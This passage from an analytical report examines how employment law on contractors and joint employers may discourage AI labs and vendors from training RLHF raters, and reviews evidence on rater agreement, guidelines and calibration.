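The suits suggest another way contractor status could make labels less consistent, even if vendors hold nothing back. A vendor that doesn't pay for training can require a lot of it at almost no cost, so it has little reason to keep the training short or make it useful. Raters have a strong reason to hurry, because a rater who earns $25 an hour gives up $25 of paid work by spending an extra unpaid hour on a confusing guideline, and loses money while waiting for an answer about what a criterion means. Two raters may receive the same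 guideline and attend the same webinar but still label differently because only one could afford the unpaid time to reread the guideline.

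## Vendors, joint employers and raters on the payroll

The raters' lawsuits named vendors, a staffing company and a few executives as defendants, but not the labs that ordered the labels. A lab that buys ratings through a vendor has no contract with the raters, does not pay them and may not know their names. But if the lab directs their work closely enough, a court may treat it as their joint employer, which shares legal responsibility for them and can be liable for their wages.

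In an example from TechEquity Collaborative's *Contract Working Conditions in Tech*, a staffing agency hires a worker, sets her wage and sends her to another firm, which directs her daily tasks and sets her hours. Both companies may be her employers.

Joint employment concerns which companies are legally responsible for a rater who is an employee, a separate question from whether the rater has been misclassified as a contractor. If a vendor treats all its raters as W-2 employees and pays them for every hour, they aren't misclassified, but the lab could still be their joint employer if its researchers direct their daily work. If the vendor calls them contractors, a court may have to decide both questions.

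Under federal wage law, joint employers are jointly and severally liable for wages, damages and overtime (DLA Piper, *US Department of Labor proposes rule clarifying joint employer status*, 2026). Workers can therefore recover the whole sum from either company. If a vendor fails to pay 500 raters $2,000 each and then goes out of business, a lab that was their joint employer owes them the full $1 million. So a vendor that puts raters on its payroll no longer has a legal reason to limit their training, but the lab still does.

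### Microsoft and its freelancers

Technology companies learned to worry about contractor classification from Microsoft, which staffed some projects with freelancers before 1990. Their contracts described them as self-employed and responsible for their own benefits. According to de Haas (1998), the freelancers in *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* worked on site in the same teams as regular employees, with the same jobs and hours. But they had badges of a different colour and different email addresses, were not invited to official company functions, and sent invoices instead of drawing a salary.

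The IRS examined Microsoft's records for 1989 and 1990 and concluded that the company controlled these workers enough to be their employer. Microsoft accepted the finding and paid its share of payroll tax. It hired some of the freelancers as regular employees, moved others to temporary employment agencies and let the rest go. Eight of them sued for the benefits they had missed, including a plan that let employees buy Microsoft shares at 85% of the market price.

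In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (1997), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the share plan covered the workers even though they had signed agreements giving up benefits. The panel left their claims under a separate savings plan to that plan's administrator. Microsoft had already conceded that the workers were employees, so the judges did not have to decide their status by weighing the coloured badges against the shared offices.

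That misclassification case turned into a dispute about joint employment in 1999, when the same court considered people who worked at Microsoft through temp agencies. Microsoft argued that they were the agencies' employees and not its own. The court answered that being employed by an agency and being employed by Microsoft were "not mutually exclusive" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Microsoft Temps Win Another Round*, 1999). FindLaw's *Recent Decisions in Vizcaino v. Microsoft Corp. Redefine the Term “Employee”* took the ruling to mean that 10,000 to 15,000 temps were presumptively Microsoft's employees, whereas Crowell & Moring stressed that they still had to meet the common-law definition.

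Microsoft settled in 2000 for $97 million, and the workers' law firm expected 8,000 to 12,000 people to share the money, according to Adams in *Microsoft Settles "Permatemp" Case for $97 Million*. The average share would be about $8,000 to $12,000 before legal fees, roughly ten times the average in Scale AI's settlement.

Some temps had worked at Microsoft for up to 14 years. In July 2000 the company began limiting assignments to 12 months, with a 100-day break before a temp could return, according to Deseret News' *Microsoft reaches settlement in lawsuit by temp workers* (2000). Two decades later *Temps in Tech*, by the workers' rights group NELP, described similar limits at technology companies, with breaks of six months. Such a cap would be awkward for a rating project because it removes raters on a fixed date, when they know the guideline best.

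The advice that followed the case went well beyond time limits. FindLaw told companies that the agency should hire, pay, evaluate and fire the workers, and "be responsible for supervising, instructing and training" them. Temps would still be trained, but by the agency, which knows less than the client about what the client wants.

The risk from *Vizcaino* was fairly narrow. Microsoft lost because of the wording of its share plan and a concession it had made about the workers' status, and FindLaw explained how to redraft a plan to keep reclassified workers out. De Haas thought the case mattered more for drawing attention to these problems than as a precedent, but the habit of keeping outsourced workers at a distance still spread.

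### Google's guide to temps, vendors and contractors

Google calls its outsourced workers TVCs, for temps, vendors and contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Google's shadow workforce of contract laborers* (2018) reported that agencies such as Adecco, Cognizant and Randstad employ many of them. In 2018, TVCs made up just under half of the company's 170,000 workers worldwide, according to Gizmodo.

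In December of that year the Guardian obtained "The ABCs of TVCs", an internal document that Google used to train its own employees in dealing with these workers. Fortune (2018) quotes its warning that working arrangements with TVCs "can carry significant risks". Employees were told not to invite TVCs to important meetings, give them company T-shirts or include them in professional development training. ITPro's *Google worried about insider threats from temporary workers and contractors* reports that the rules were meant to prevent leaks and to keep Google from becoming a joint employer.

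Fear of leaks would explain the rule about meetings, but it is a poor reason to keep workers out of a public speaking course. The bar on training is therefore good evidence that joint-employer law has led at least one large technology company to withhold some training. It is weaker evidence about training in rating, because professional development usually means courses that help a person's career, and a company can refuse those while still explaining its rating guidelines in detail. The document also predates chatbots and covered every kind of outsourced worker, so it does not establish how Google treats its raters today.

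Google also restricted the tools these workers could use. In April 2018 it shut TVCs out of its internal chat forums, three former workers told Business Insider. Another said she could not get into many of the company's systems and that "you can only do half of your job" as a result. Staff called one cut in access the "TVC Lockdown". Google told Fortune (2019) that this was a standard measure to protect customer data, and that temporary staff still had the tools they needed. Security is a believable motive, and a lab with an unreleased model would have the same one. Whatever the motive, people who lose a shared forum also lose a place to ask what an instruction means.

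In a 2016 court brief, Microsoft argued that a broad joint-employer test would discourage it from directing its contractors to give their workers benefits, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Is Fighting a New Rule* (2016). Microsoft wanted a narrow test, so it had an interest in making this argument. But the same reasoning applies to training. If telling a supplier how to treat its workers can count as control over them, a cautious company will tell its suppliers less.

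### The current federal tests

Two federal agencies deal with joint employment, and they use different tests.

In February 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to form a union, formally reinstated its 2020 rule on joint employers. The 2020 rule replaced a broader one from 2023 that a court had struck down before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) notes that this changed nothing in practice. Under the reinstated rule, a company is a joint employer only if it has and actually exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment. These terms include wages, hours, hiring, discipline, supervision and direction (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

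Control over one of them is enough, so a lab with no say over pay could still become a joint employer through supervision. Under the rule, a company exercises direct control over supervision if it instructs another employer's workers in how to do their work, or appraises their performance. Limited and routine instructions about what to do, and where and when to do it, do not count, nor does sporadic or isolated control.

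If a lab's researcher spoke to one rater employed by a vendor about one label, that would hardly be substantial control. If the researcher led a compulsory weekly session correcting how the vendor's raters reason, that would be regular instruction on how to do the work, and the lab might then have to bargain with the raters' union if they formed one. This risk arises only if the raters are employees, because federal labour law gives genuine contractors no right to union bargaining. The rule may not last, since the Service Employees International Union is challenging it in a federal appeals court (James and Blakely, 2026, *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*).

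The Department of Labor handles wages and overtime. It has had no joint-employer rule for wage law since 2021, and federal courts use differing tests in the meantime, as Schwabe's *Joint Employer Status Under the FLSA, FMLA, and MSPA* (2026) explains. In April 2026 the Department proposed a new rule, separate from its November rule on contractor status. Comments closed on 22 June, and by early December the Department had not published a final version. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) would examine whether the second company:

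- hires or fires the employee
- supervises and controls the employee's schedule or conditions of employment to a substantial degree
- determines the employee's rate and method of payment
- maintains the employee's employment records

Other facts could also matter, but if all four factors pointed to the same answer, there would be a "substantial likelihood" that it was right. Control that a company reserves but does not use would count for less than control it exercises. Quality control standards meant to keep the work product consistent would not count at all.

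The proposal would suit a lab that wants to hold raters to a guideline. A lab that ran calibration sessions but left hiring, pay and records to the vendor would meet one factor at most. If it also picked which raters stayed on the project and fixed their hourly rate, it would meet up to three, which would weaken its position. But until the Department adopts a final rule, a lab has to plan for whichever test the local federal court uses.

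State law also applies. In *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that produce merchants who bought strawberries from a farmer did not employ his pickers. The merchants' representatives visited the fields, explained how the fruit should be packed and pointed out mistakes to the pickers, but the farmer alone hired and paid the pickers and set their hours. A lab could cite the case to defend a researcher who explains the guideline to a vendor's raters and points out wrong labels. That defense would be weaker if the researcher also decided when the raters worked and which of them the vendor should drop.

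### Google and the YouTube Music workers

The dispute over who employs Google's outsourced workers went furthest in Austin, Texas, where more than 40 people worked on YouTube Music through Cognizant. They voted to join the Alphabet Workers Union in 2023. The Labor Board found Google to be their joint employer, and in January 2024 it ruled that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain. The board's broader 2023 joint-employer rule never took effect, so Google lost under the narrower standard that applies now.

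Google maintained that Cognizant was the only employer. Its contract with Cognizant ended within weeks of the ruling, and the workers lost their jobs. A federal appeals court later found the dispute moot because the contract had expired, so it did not decide whether Google had been a joint employer.

Google takes the same position about workers who, unlike these, rate chatbots. In August 2025, GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Google then told WIRED that they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that those firms were responsible for working conditions. Some of the raters had been campaigning over pay and job security, and two filed complaints with the Labor Board alleging retaliation.

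Google's argument that it is only a customer is easier to defend if its own staff stay out of the raters' daily work. Companies that expect to make this argument therefore have a reason to limit contact between their researchers and the raters, even if the researchers would rather talk to them.

### A correction that passes through the vendor

Suppose a vendor employs 200 raters for a lab, and a researcher at the lab is reading a sample of their labels. One rater compared two responses to a question about how many people died in a medieval plague, and preferred the one that gave a single figure to the one that gave a range. The researcher would have chosen the range, because historians disagree about the number.

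The rater might dislike hedging in general, might have found that figure in an encyclopedia, or might have followed a line in the guideline about rewarding direct answers. The researcher could find out which in a minute of conversation and correct the actual cause.

Suppose the lab's lawyers want all instructions to go through the vendor. The researcher writes to the lab's vendor manager, explaining that giving a range is better when sources disagree and worse when they agree. The vendor manager forwards the note to a project manager at the vendor, who has dozens of other notes to handle and shortens it to an instruction not to mark responses down for hedging. A team leader posts this in the raters' channel. Raters who follow it will accept a response that hedges about the boiling point of water at sea level, even though sources agree on it.

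The note reached the rater without its condition or the example that would have made the condition clear. The managers were passing on an instruction, so nobody asked the rater anything. If the rater had been following the guideline correctly, the guideline was at fault, and the lab still does not know that.

Raters keep labeling until the note arrives. If that takes three working days and each of the 200 raters compares 40 pairs a day, they record 24,000 labels in the meantime, and those who share the misunderstanding keep applying it. GlobalLogic's use of subcontractors suggests that some notes have to pass through another company before they reach raters.

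Employment law only partly explains this. Large outsourced projects have layers of managers anyway, vendors do not want clients to get to know their best raters well enough to hire them, and labs want to keep unreleased work secret. The law also allows more contact than a cautious lawyer might, since neither the Labor Board's rule nor the Department of Labor's proposal would make a lab a joint employer because of an occasional conversation. Regular conversations do carry that risk, and they are also the most likely to reveal a misunderstanding early.

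### Raters on the payroll

A lab can avoid both problems by employing its raters directly. Because it has then accepted an employer's responsibilities, it can train the raters, watch them work and correct their reasoning without weakening its legal position.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, chose this route for many of its raters, whom it calls AI tutors. By 2025 they were the company's largest team, with about 1,500 people. That July it told them to install Hubstaff, the same time-tracking software that Outlier uses. When an employer does this, it may annoy people or raise questions of privacy, but it does not endanger a claim that they are contractors.

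In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the tutors, mostly generalists, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Being employees had not made their jobs secure. The lab lost whatever training it had given them in judging Grok's responses, as it would have if a vendor had ended their contracts.

Google's raters are usually employed by a vendor. One vendor, GlobalLogic, began hiring "super raters" in 2023, many of them with advanced degrees, and paid those it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour. People who did similar work through its subcontractors got $18 to $22. Telus also employs raters in the United States, but it has advertised for freelance content reviewers, so knowing the vendor is not enough to tell whether a rater is an employee or a contractor.

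The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that these employees are not well trained, so contractor status is probably not the main thing keeping vendors from training raters properly. About a fifth of the sample were contractors, and 87% of respondents reported inadequate training. Even if that 87% included every contractor, it must also have included more than four in five of the employees, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions.

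The survey may have attracted people with grievances, and respondents judged for themselves what counted as adequate. But the figure is so high that contractor status can't be the only obstacle to good training. Vendors have to pay employees while they learn, and a vendor that has promised cheap labels has little money for that.

The survey does not completely rule out employment law as a cause of the complaints about training, because most of the employees in it worked for vendors. The vendors could train them without risk, but a client worried about joint employment might still have kept its researchers away. Comparing these employees with raters employed directly by a lab would help to separate legal causes from others, since neither classification nor joint employment is a concern for that group. If the directly employed raters complained about training just as often, cost or neglect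 would be the more likely cause.

### What 36 hours of training would cost

In a hypothetical project, a company employs 1,000 raters at $30 an hour for 26 weeks. Each rater spends 10 hours on onboarding before the project starts and then an hour a week on calibration, for a total of 36 hours. Across all the raters, that comes to 36,000 hours and $1.08 million in wages. The employer's 7.65% share of payroll tax adds about $83,000.

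If the raters also spend 30 hours a week rating, they earn $23.4 million for that work, so training and calibration add less than 5% to the wage bill. This figure excludes pay for the people who run the sessions and assumes that no raters leave. If half the raters left midway and the company replaced them, onboarding the replacements would cost another $150,000 in wages.

Payroll tax on the employees' rating hours alone is about $1.8 million, well above their wages for training. The employees cost about $2.95 million more than contractors who earn the same hourly rate but aren't paid for training, a difference of nearly 13% of the wages for rating. Unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and any health cover or paid leave would add to that.

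A company could instead keep the raters as contractors and pay them the $1.08 million for their training time. No law prevents this, and it would save the payroll tax, at least until someone successfully challenged the raters' status. It would also remove their reason to rush through the guideline. But a vendor with a fixed price per label would have to pay for this out of its own margin, while the lab would get most of the benefit of more uniform labels.

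## Whether training makes raters more consistent

Paying 1,000 raters for 36 hours of training makes sense only if the training improves their labels. The argument's first premise, that consistent labels require training, correction and a single guideline, assumes that it does. A detailed guideline can make raters agree much more often. The evidence for training sessions and feedback is weaker because it comes from fewer controlled experiments, mostly on tasks other than comparing chatbot responses.

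### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. If two raters compare 100 pairs of responses and prefer the same response in 73, their agreement is 73%.

Guessing also produces agreement, however. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will match about half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

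$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harmful content, and each marks 10 as harmful. They mark the same 5 as harmful and the same 85 as harmless, so they agree 90% of the time. By chance they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. If the same raters had compared pairs of responses and each had chosen A half the time, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. A high agreement percentage can therefore mean little when one label is rare, as it often is in safety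 work.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of raters and have roughly the same interpretation. None of these measures requires knowing the right answer.

### Why raters disagree

For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has never repaid a loan. Response A advises against lending in two sentences. Response B describes how either choice could affect the family and leaves the decision to the user. The lab wants its chatbot to commit to an answer, so it instructs raters in its guideline to prefer "direct" responses, hoping they will choose A.

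Three raters choose B anyway. One is tired and clicks the wrong button. Another thinks "direct" means free of padding, sees no padding in either response and picks the more thorough one. The third understands the guideline but believes family comes first, and won't reward a chatbot for telling someone to refuse a brother.

The lab receives three identical labels, but each needs a different remedy. Breaks and accuracy checks reduce slips. Training and calibration help most with the misunderstanding about "direct". The lab can tell the last rater to set personal views aside, but the label then records the lab's values instead of the rater's.

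It is hard to know how much each cause contributes, but people's disagreement with themselves is some evidence. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that people gave before and after a project on recognising techniques of social influence. Agreement (alpha) averaged 0.44 between one person's two sets of labels and about 0.32 between different people. If stable differences in values explained most of the disagreement, people should have matched their own earlier labels far more closely, although some may have changed their answers because they had learned something.

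Raters sometimes disagree because a single question covers two qualities. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may be safer but less helpful than one that explains it, and raters who must pick an overall winner will weigh safety and helpfulness differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters about the two separately. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

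A lab can also ask raters which part of the guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. The rater who misunderstood "direct" would then cite the rule about directness to justify choosing B, and the lab would know which word to explain.

### When a lab wants raters to agree

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two purposes for collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one belief spelled out in the guideline. A social media company needs this kind of data to train a model that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, as they would in a survey. Disagreement in a prescriptive project means that a rater has made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear, but in a descriptive project it may be what the researcher wanted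 to find. The paper mainly criticizes datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches, because these datasets neither capture a range of views nor apply one view consistently.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* makes a finer division, based on why a lab should pay attention to raters. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

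High agreement is a sensible goal for raters who stand in for the designers, and for raters who judge facts, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. It is the wrong goal if the lab wants to know whether the public finds song lyrics offensive, since the public may be divided. It is also the wrong goal if raters are supposed to settle a political question for the public, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because training them to agree with the lab would defeat the purpose of asking them.

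Guidelines often leave raters unsure which of these jobs they are doing. OpenAI once told its raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low.

The first premise is therefore relevant only to a lab that wants its raters to apply a common standard. A lab that wanted to capture the range of public opinion would have less reason to train its raters, so restrictions on training contractors would affect it less.

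### How OpenAI trained its contractors

OpenAI began managing its raters closely after an early project produced disappointing results. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers working through Scale chose the best of several summaries and agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time. The model learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor.

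In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept what they called a "hands-on relationship" with their raters, whom they found through Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. Before hiring most of the raters, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters and drafted instructions.

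New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep raters who were too slow or agreed with them too rarely. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the people involved. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss a difficult comparison with a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

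They also told raters what order to work in. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, a rater had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, because this exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. This was a clever way to get better labels, but it is also control over the method of work.

The raters in this project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed among themselves, but people who have just discussed a summary may well agree on it without agreeing more on the next one.

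OpenAI continued to manage contractors this way. It hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. OpenAI onboarded those who passed, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a chat room. It revised the instructions when they turned out to be confusing. It also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content.

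Other OpenAI teams used similar practices. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions by searching the web, describes a paid trial, an instructional video and manual checks for 56 contractors, 46 of whom came from Surge AI. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave the first detailed feedback on their work, and the first could reply. The contractors for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) were paid by the hour and received instructions over Slack.

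This counts against the fourth premise, that companies hold back on training to protect their raters' contractor status. OpenAI trained its contractors, corrected them, and published the details. But these were research projects with a few dozen raters each, and OpenAI ran them before Crowley and McKinney sued vendors over misclassification. Some of the raters vendors supplied may also have been the vendors' employees rather than contractors.

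### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It let raters interpret its concepts for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Instead, it selected them for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80% of the data from the first group of raters.

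Anthropic did give raters some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. It did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The company also invited its regular raters to a Slack channel. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes the channel as a place to discuss hard cases, and objects that it mixed the designers' judgement with the raters'. Anthropic's own paper says instead that the channel was meant to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems.

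Anthropic later found that its researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which it called poor. Reward models trained on the data still did much better than ordinary language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic had hoped that a large, varied dataset would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more strictly checked one, but the paper did not test this. The results do show that a lab can train a much better model on labels its own researchers often disagree with.

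This looks like the restraint that the fourth premise describes, but Anthropic gave diversity and cost as its reasons and did not mention employment law.

### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

It is tempting to put OpenAI's 77% beside Anthropic's 63% and credit the difference to training. The figures measure different things.

| Work | Raters with researchers | Raters with each other | What affects the figures |
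|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 38% for summaries, 44% for sentiment | – | Raters chose from several options, so they would match less often by chance |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 77% | 72% | Ties are left out, and the two figures cover different sets of summaries |
| *WebGPT* | 74% | 73% | A tie set against a preference counts as half an agreement |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | – | 72.6% | Prompts covered many kinds of task, and raters ranked four to nine responses at once |
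| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 63% | – | Conversations were open-ended, and raters used their own definitions |

Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the items are. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. That range is wider than the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreement rates.

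The published InstructGPT figures do not support the idea that screening raters improved their agreement. The raters OpenAI had screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random, so the difference does not show that screening made agreement worse.

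Later writers sometimes misreport who agreed with whom. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives Anthropic's 63% as the rate of agreement among its raters, but it was the rate between raters and researchers. Two raters could almost always agree with each other and still disagree with a researcher more than a third of the time.

### More recent protocols

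According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on disagreement between raters, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. Legal caution or competition could explain this. Most of the detailed protocols published since then come from academics and from teams that release their data.

One of the most intensive training programmes was for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements. The researchers' first arrangement led to frequent disputes over what made a response harmless, such as whether it also had to be correct, which they blamed on criteria that were too simple. They then worked with a vendor, AIJet, whose managers trained the raters, collected their questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. The vendor's own inspectors checked the labels, and the researchers accepted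 a batch only if at least 90% of the labels they inspected met their standards. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

That improvement is about as large as any reported for this kind of work, and it came from a vendor passing questions back and forth, so researchers did not need to supervise raters themselves. But the project had no comparison group, and practice, better criteria and the threat of rejected batches could each have produced some of the gain.

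Several protocols from 2025 and 2026 combine a short course with checks during the work. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters who judged feedback on fiction read a tutorial and took a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. The researchers checked agreement and working time after every batch, and had other people redo about 360 responses from raters who did not meet the standard.

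For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five political science graduate students in France earned €25 an hour to divide citizens' proposals into statements, premises and solutions. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficult cases and the fifth received a report. A measure of how differently they divided the same text then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Their accuracy in labelling the parts rose from 64% to 66% on average, while the median rose from 63% to 77%. The researchers thought the meeting had greatly helped, but the average gains are less impressive and might have come from practice.

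*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models, gave its raters help from AI instead. Raters without such tools matched the project's verified labels on 81% of objective items and 76% of subjective ones. A process that combined human guidance, a language model and retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%. People on the same project had produced the verified labels, so these figures partly measure how well the process reproduces the project's own earlier decisions.

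### Experiments on guidelines

The cleanest experiment on consistency tested written guidelines. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and asked them all to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech.

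Raters with the detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). Those who gave their personal feelings agreed 73.9% of the time (kappa 0.20), and those with the short definition agreed 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.15). These kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the last two groups, so the one-paragraph definition did almost nothing to make raters more consistent.

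A guideline that only defines criteria is among the easier practices to defend legally as a specification of the result. The raters in this experiment attended no weekly sessions, and nobody corrected their reasoning. If the same held for preference labels, a company could get much of the consistency it wanted without the kinds of training that most endanger contractor status. But deciding whether a tweet is hateful is simpler than comparing two long answers about tax law, and raters may need more help to apply a 50-page guideline.

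*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, autumn 2026) also found that the wording of the rules matters. The three researchers took classification tasks from 14 political science articles and labelled 100 texts for each, working separately and without discussing hard cases. They also gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. The texts that divided the researchers tended to divide the models and the crowdworkers too, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or rules rather than carelessness. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, they agreed more with one another and with the more capable models.

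### Experiments on training and feedback

Experiments on training crowdworkers have mostly measured the quality of their work, not how often they agree. Dow and colleagues, in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), had crowdworkers write reviews of products they owned. Some received no feedback, some assessed their own reviews, and some received an expert's assessment. Both kinds of assessment produced better reviews than no feedback, and workers who heard from an expert revised more. A company might therefore get some of the benefit of correction by having raters check their own work, which requires much less supervision.

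Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) ran a much larger experiment on Mechanical Turk, with about 68,000 annotations of subjective material. Screening workers for the abilities a task required and training them in basic techniques for coding text clearly improved accuracy. These methods also did better than a well-known scheme that rewards workers for truthful answers.

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu et al., 2016) measured how better labels affected a trained model. Workers identified facts in sentences, such as where a person was born. Before starting, they went through "gated instruction": they completed an interactive tutorial, got feedback on their mistakes and had to pass a test. Adding their labels to automatically generated ones raised the model's F1 score, which combines how many facts it finds with how many of its findings are right, from 0.40 to 0.60. Earlier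 attempts to use crowdworkers for this task had brought very little improvement. Because gated instruction combines training with screening, the gain can't be attributed to training alone.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because managers who rate their staff also apply the same form differently. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains each quality on the form and shows examples of good, average and poor performance. The managers then rate practice cases, compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss the differences. This closely resembles calibration with gold items. Woehr and Huffcutt combined the results of earlier experiments in 1994 and found that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. An updated review by Roch and colleagues in 2012 put the effect at about 0.5 standard deviations, which would make the average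 trained rater more accurate than roughly 69% of untrained ones.

This is probably the best evidence that calibration works, and it covers many experiments. However, the ratings concern job performance, and managers fill in far fewer forms than AI feedback raters produce labels.

Practice without correction seems to do much less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, people became steadily faster over the project, but agreement between them (alpha) rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could be chance. Agreement rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and did not rise among non-experts. A vendor's raters may therefore not become more consistent just by doing thousands of tasks, especially if they are generalists.

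### Feedback through an intermediary

Many labs have indirect contact with a vendor's raters. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with direct contact at IBM. From May 2024 to May 2025, the study followed two groups who wrote conversations for testing chatbots that look up documents. One group was seven people inside IBM who could talk to the researchers. The other was 40 people at an outside annotation service, whose representative relayed every instruction, question and piece of feedback.

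The internal group spent more time on its conversations and produced better ones, while the external group produced more conversations, with greater variety. This fits the concern that corrections lose detail when a vendor relays them, as happened when the note about hedging reached raters without its condition.

But IBM also paid its internal raters by the hour, while the outside service's raters had an incentive to finish more tasks. Someone paid per conversation would probably write faster and less carefully even if they could talk to the researchers directly. The study also measured the quality of written conversations, so we can't use it to estimate how much direct contact would improve agreement on preference labels.

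The evidence is thinnest for preference labels. The summarisation project and BeaverTails both trained their raters and reported agreement, but neither randomly left some raters untrained for comparison. The first premise, that a company *must* train and correct its raters, is too strong given current evidence. A company that wants a common standard does need a detailed guideline. Training and feedback probably help raters apply it, perhaps considerably on difficult tasks, but nobody has measured how much they help with the work that most concerns AI labs.

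### Raters who agree on the wrong answer

The main objection is that training may teach raters to agree without making them more accurate. Suppose two raters each pick the better response 84% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 73% of pairs. If a trainer then persuades both that the longer response is always better, they will agree on every pair, but their accuracy will fall to the percentage of pairs in which the longer response is better.

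Something similar happened in early research on workplace ratings. Trainers used to warn managers against common errors, such as giving everybody high marks or letting one good quality influence every rating. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that raters who had this training made fewer of those errors but became less accurate, because they had learned to produce ratings that looked respectable. Frame-of-reference training did better because it taught raters what good and bad performance were. Its reviewers measured accuracy directly.

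Perfect agreement among InstructGPT's raters would have been undesirable in one respect, because OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". The more consistently raters had followed the first instruction, the more consistently their labels would have favoured helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness.

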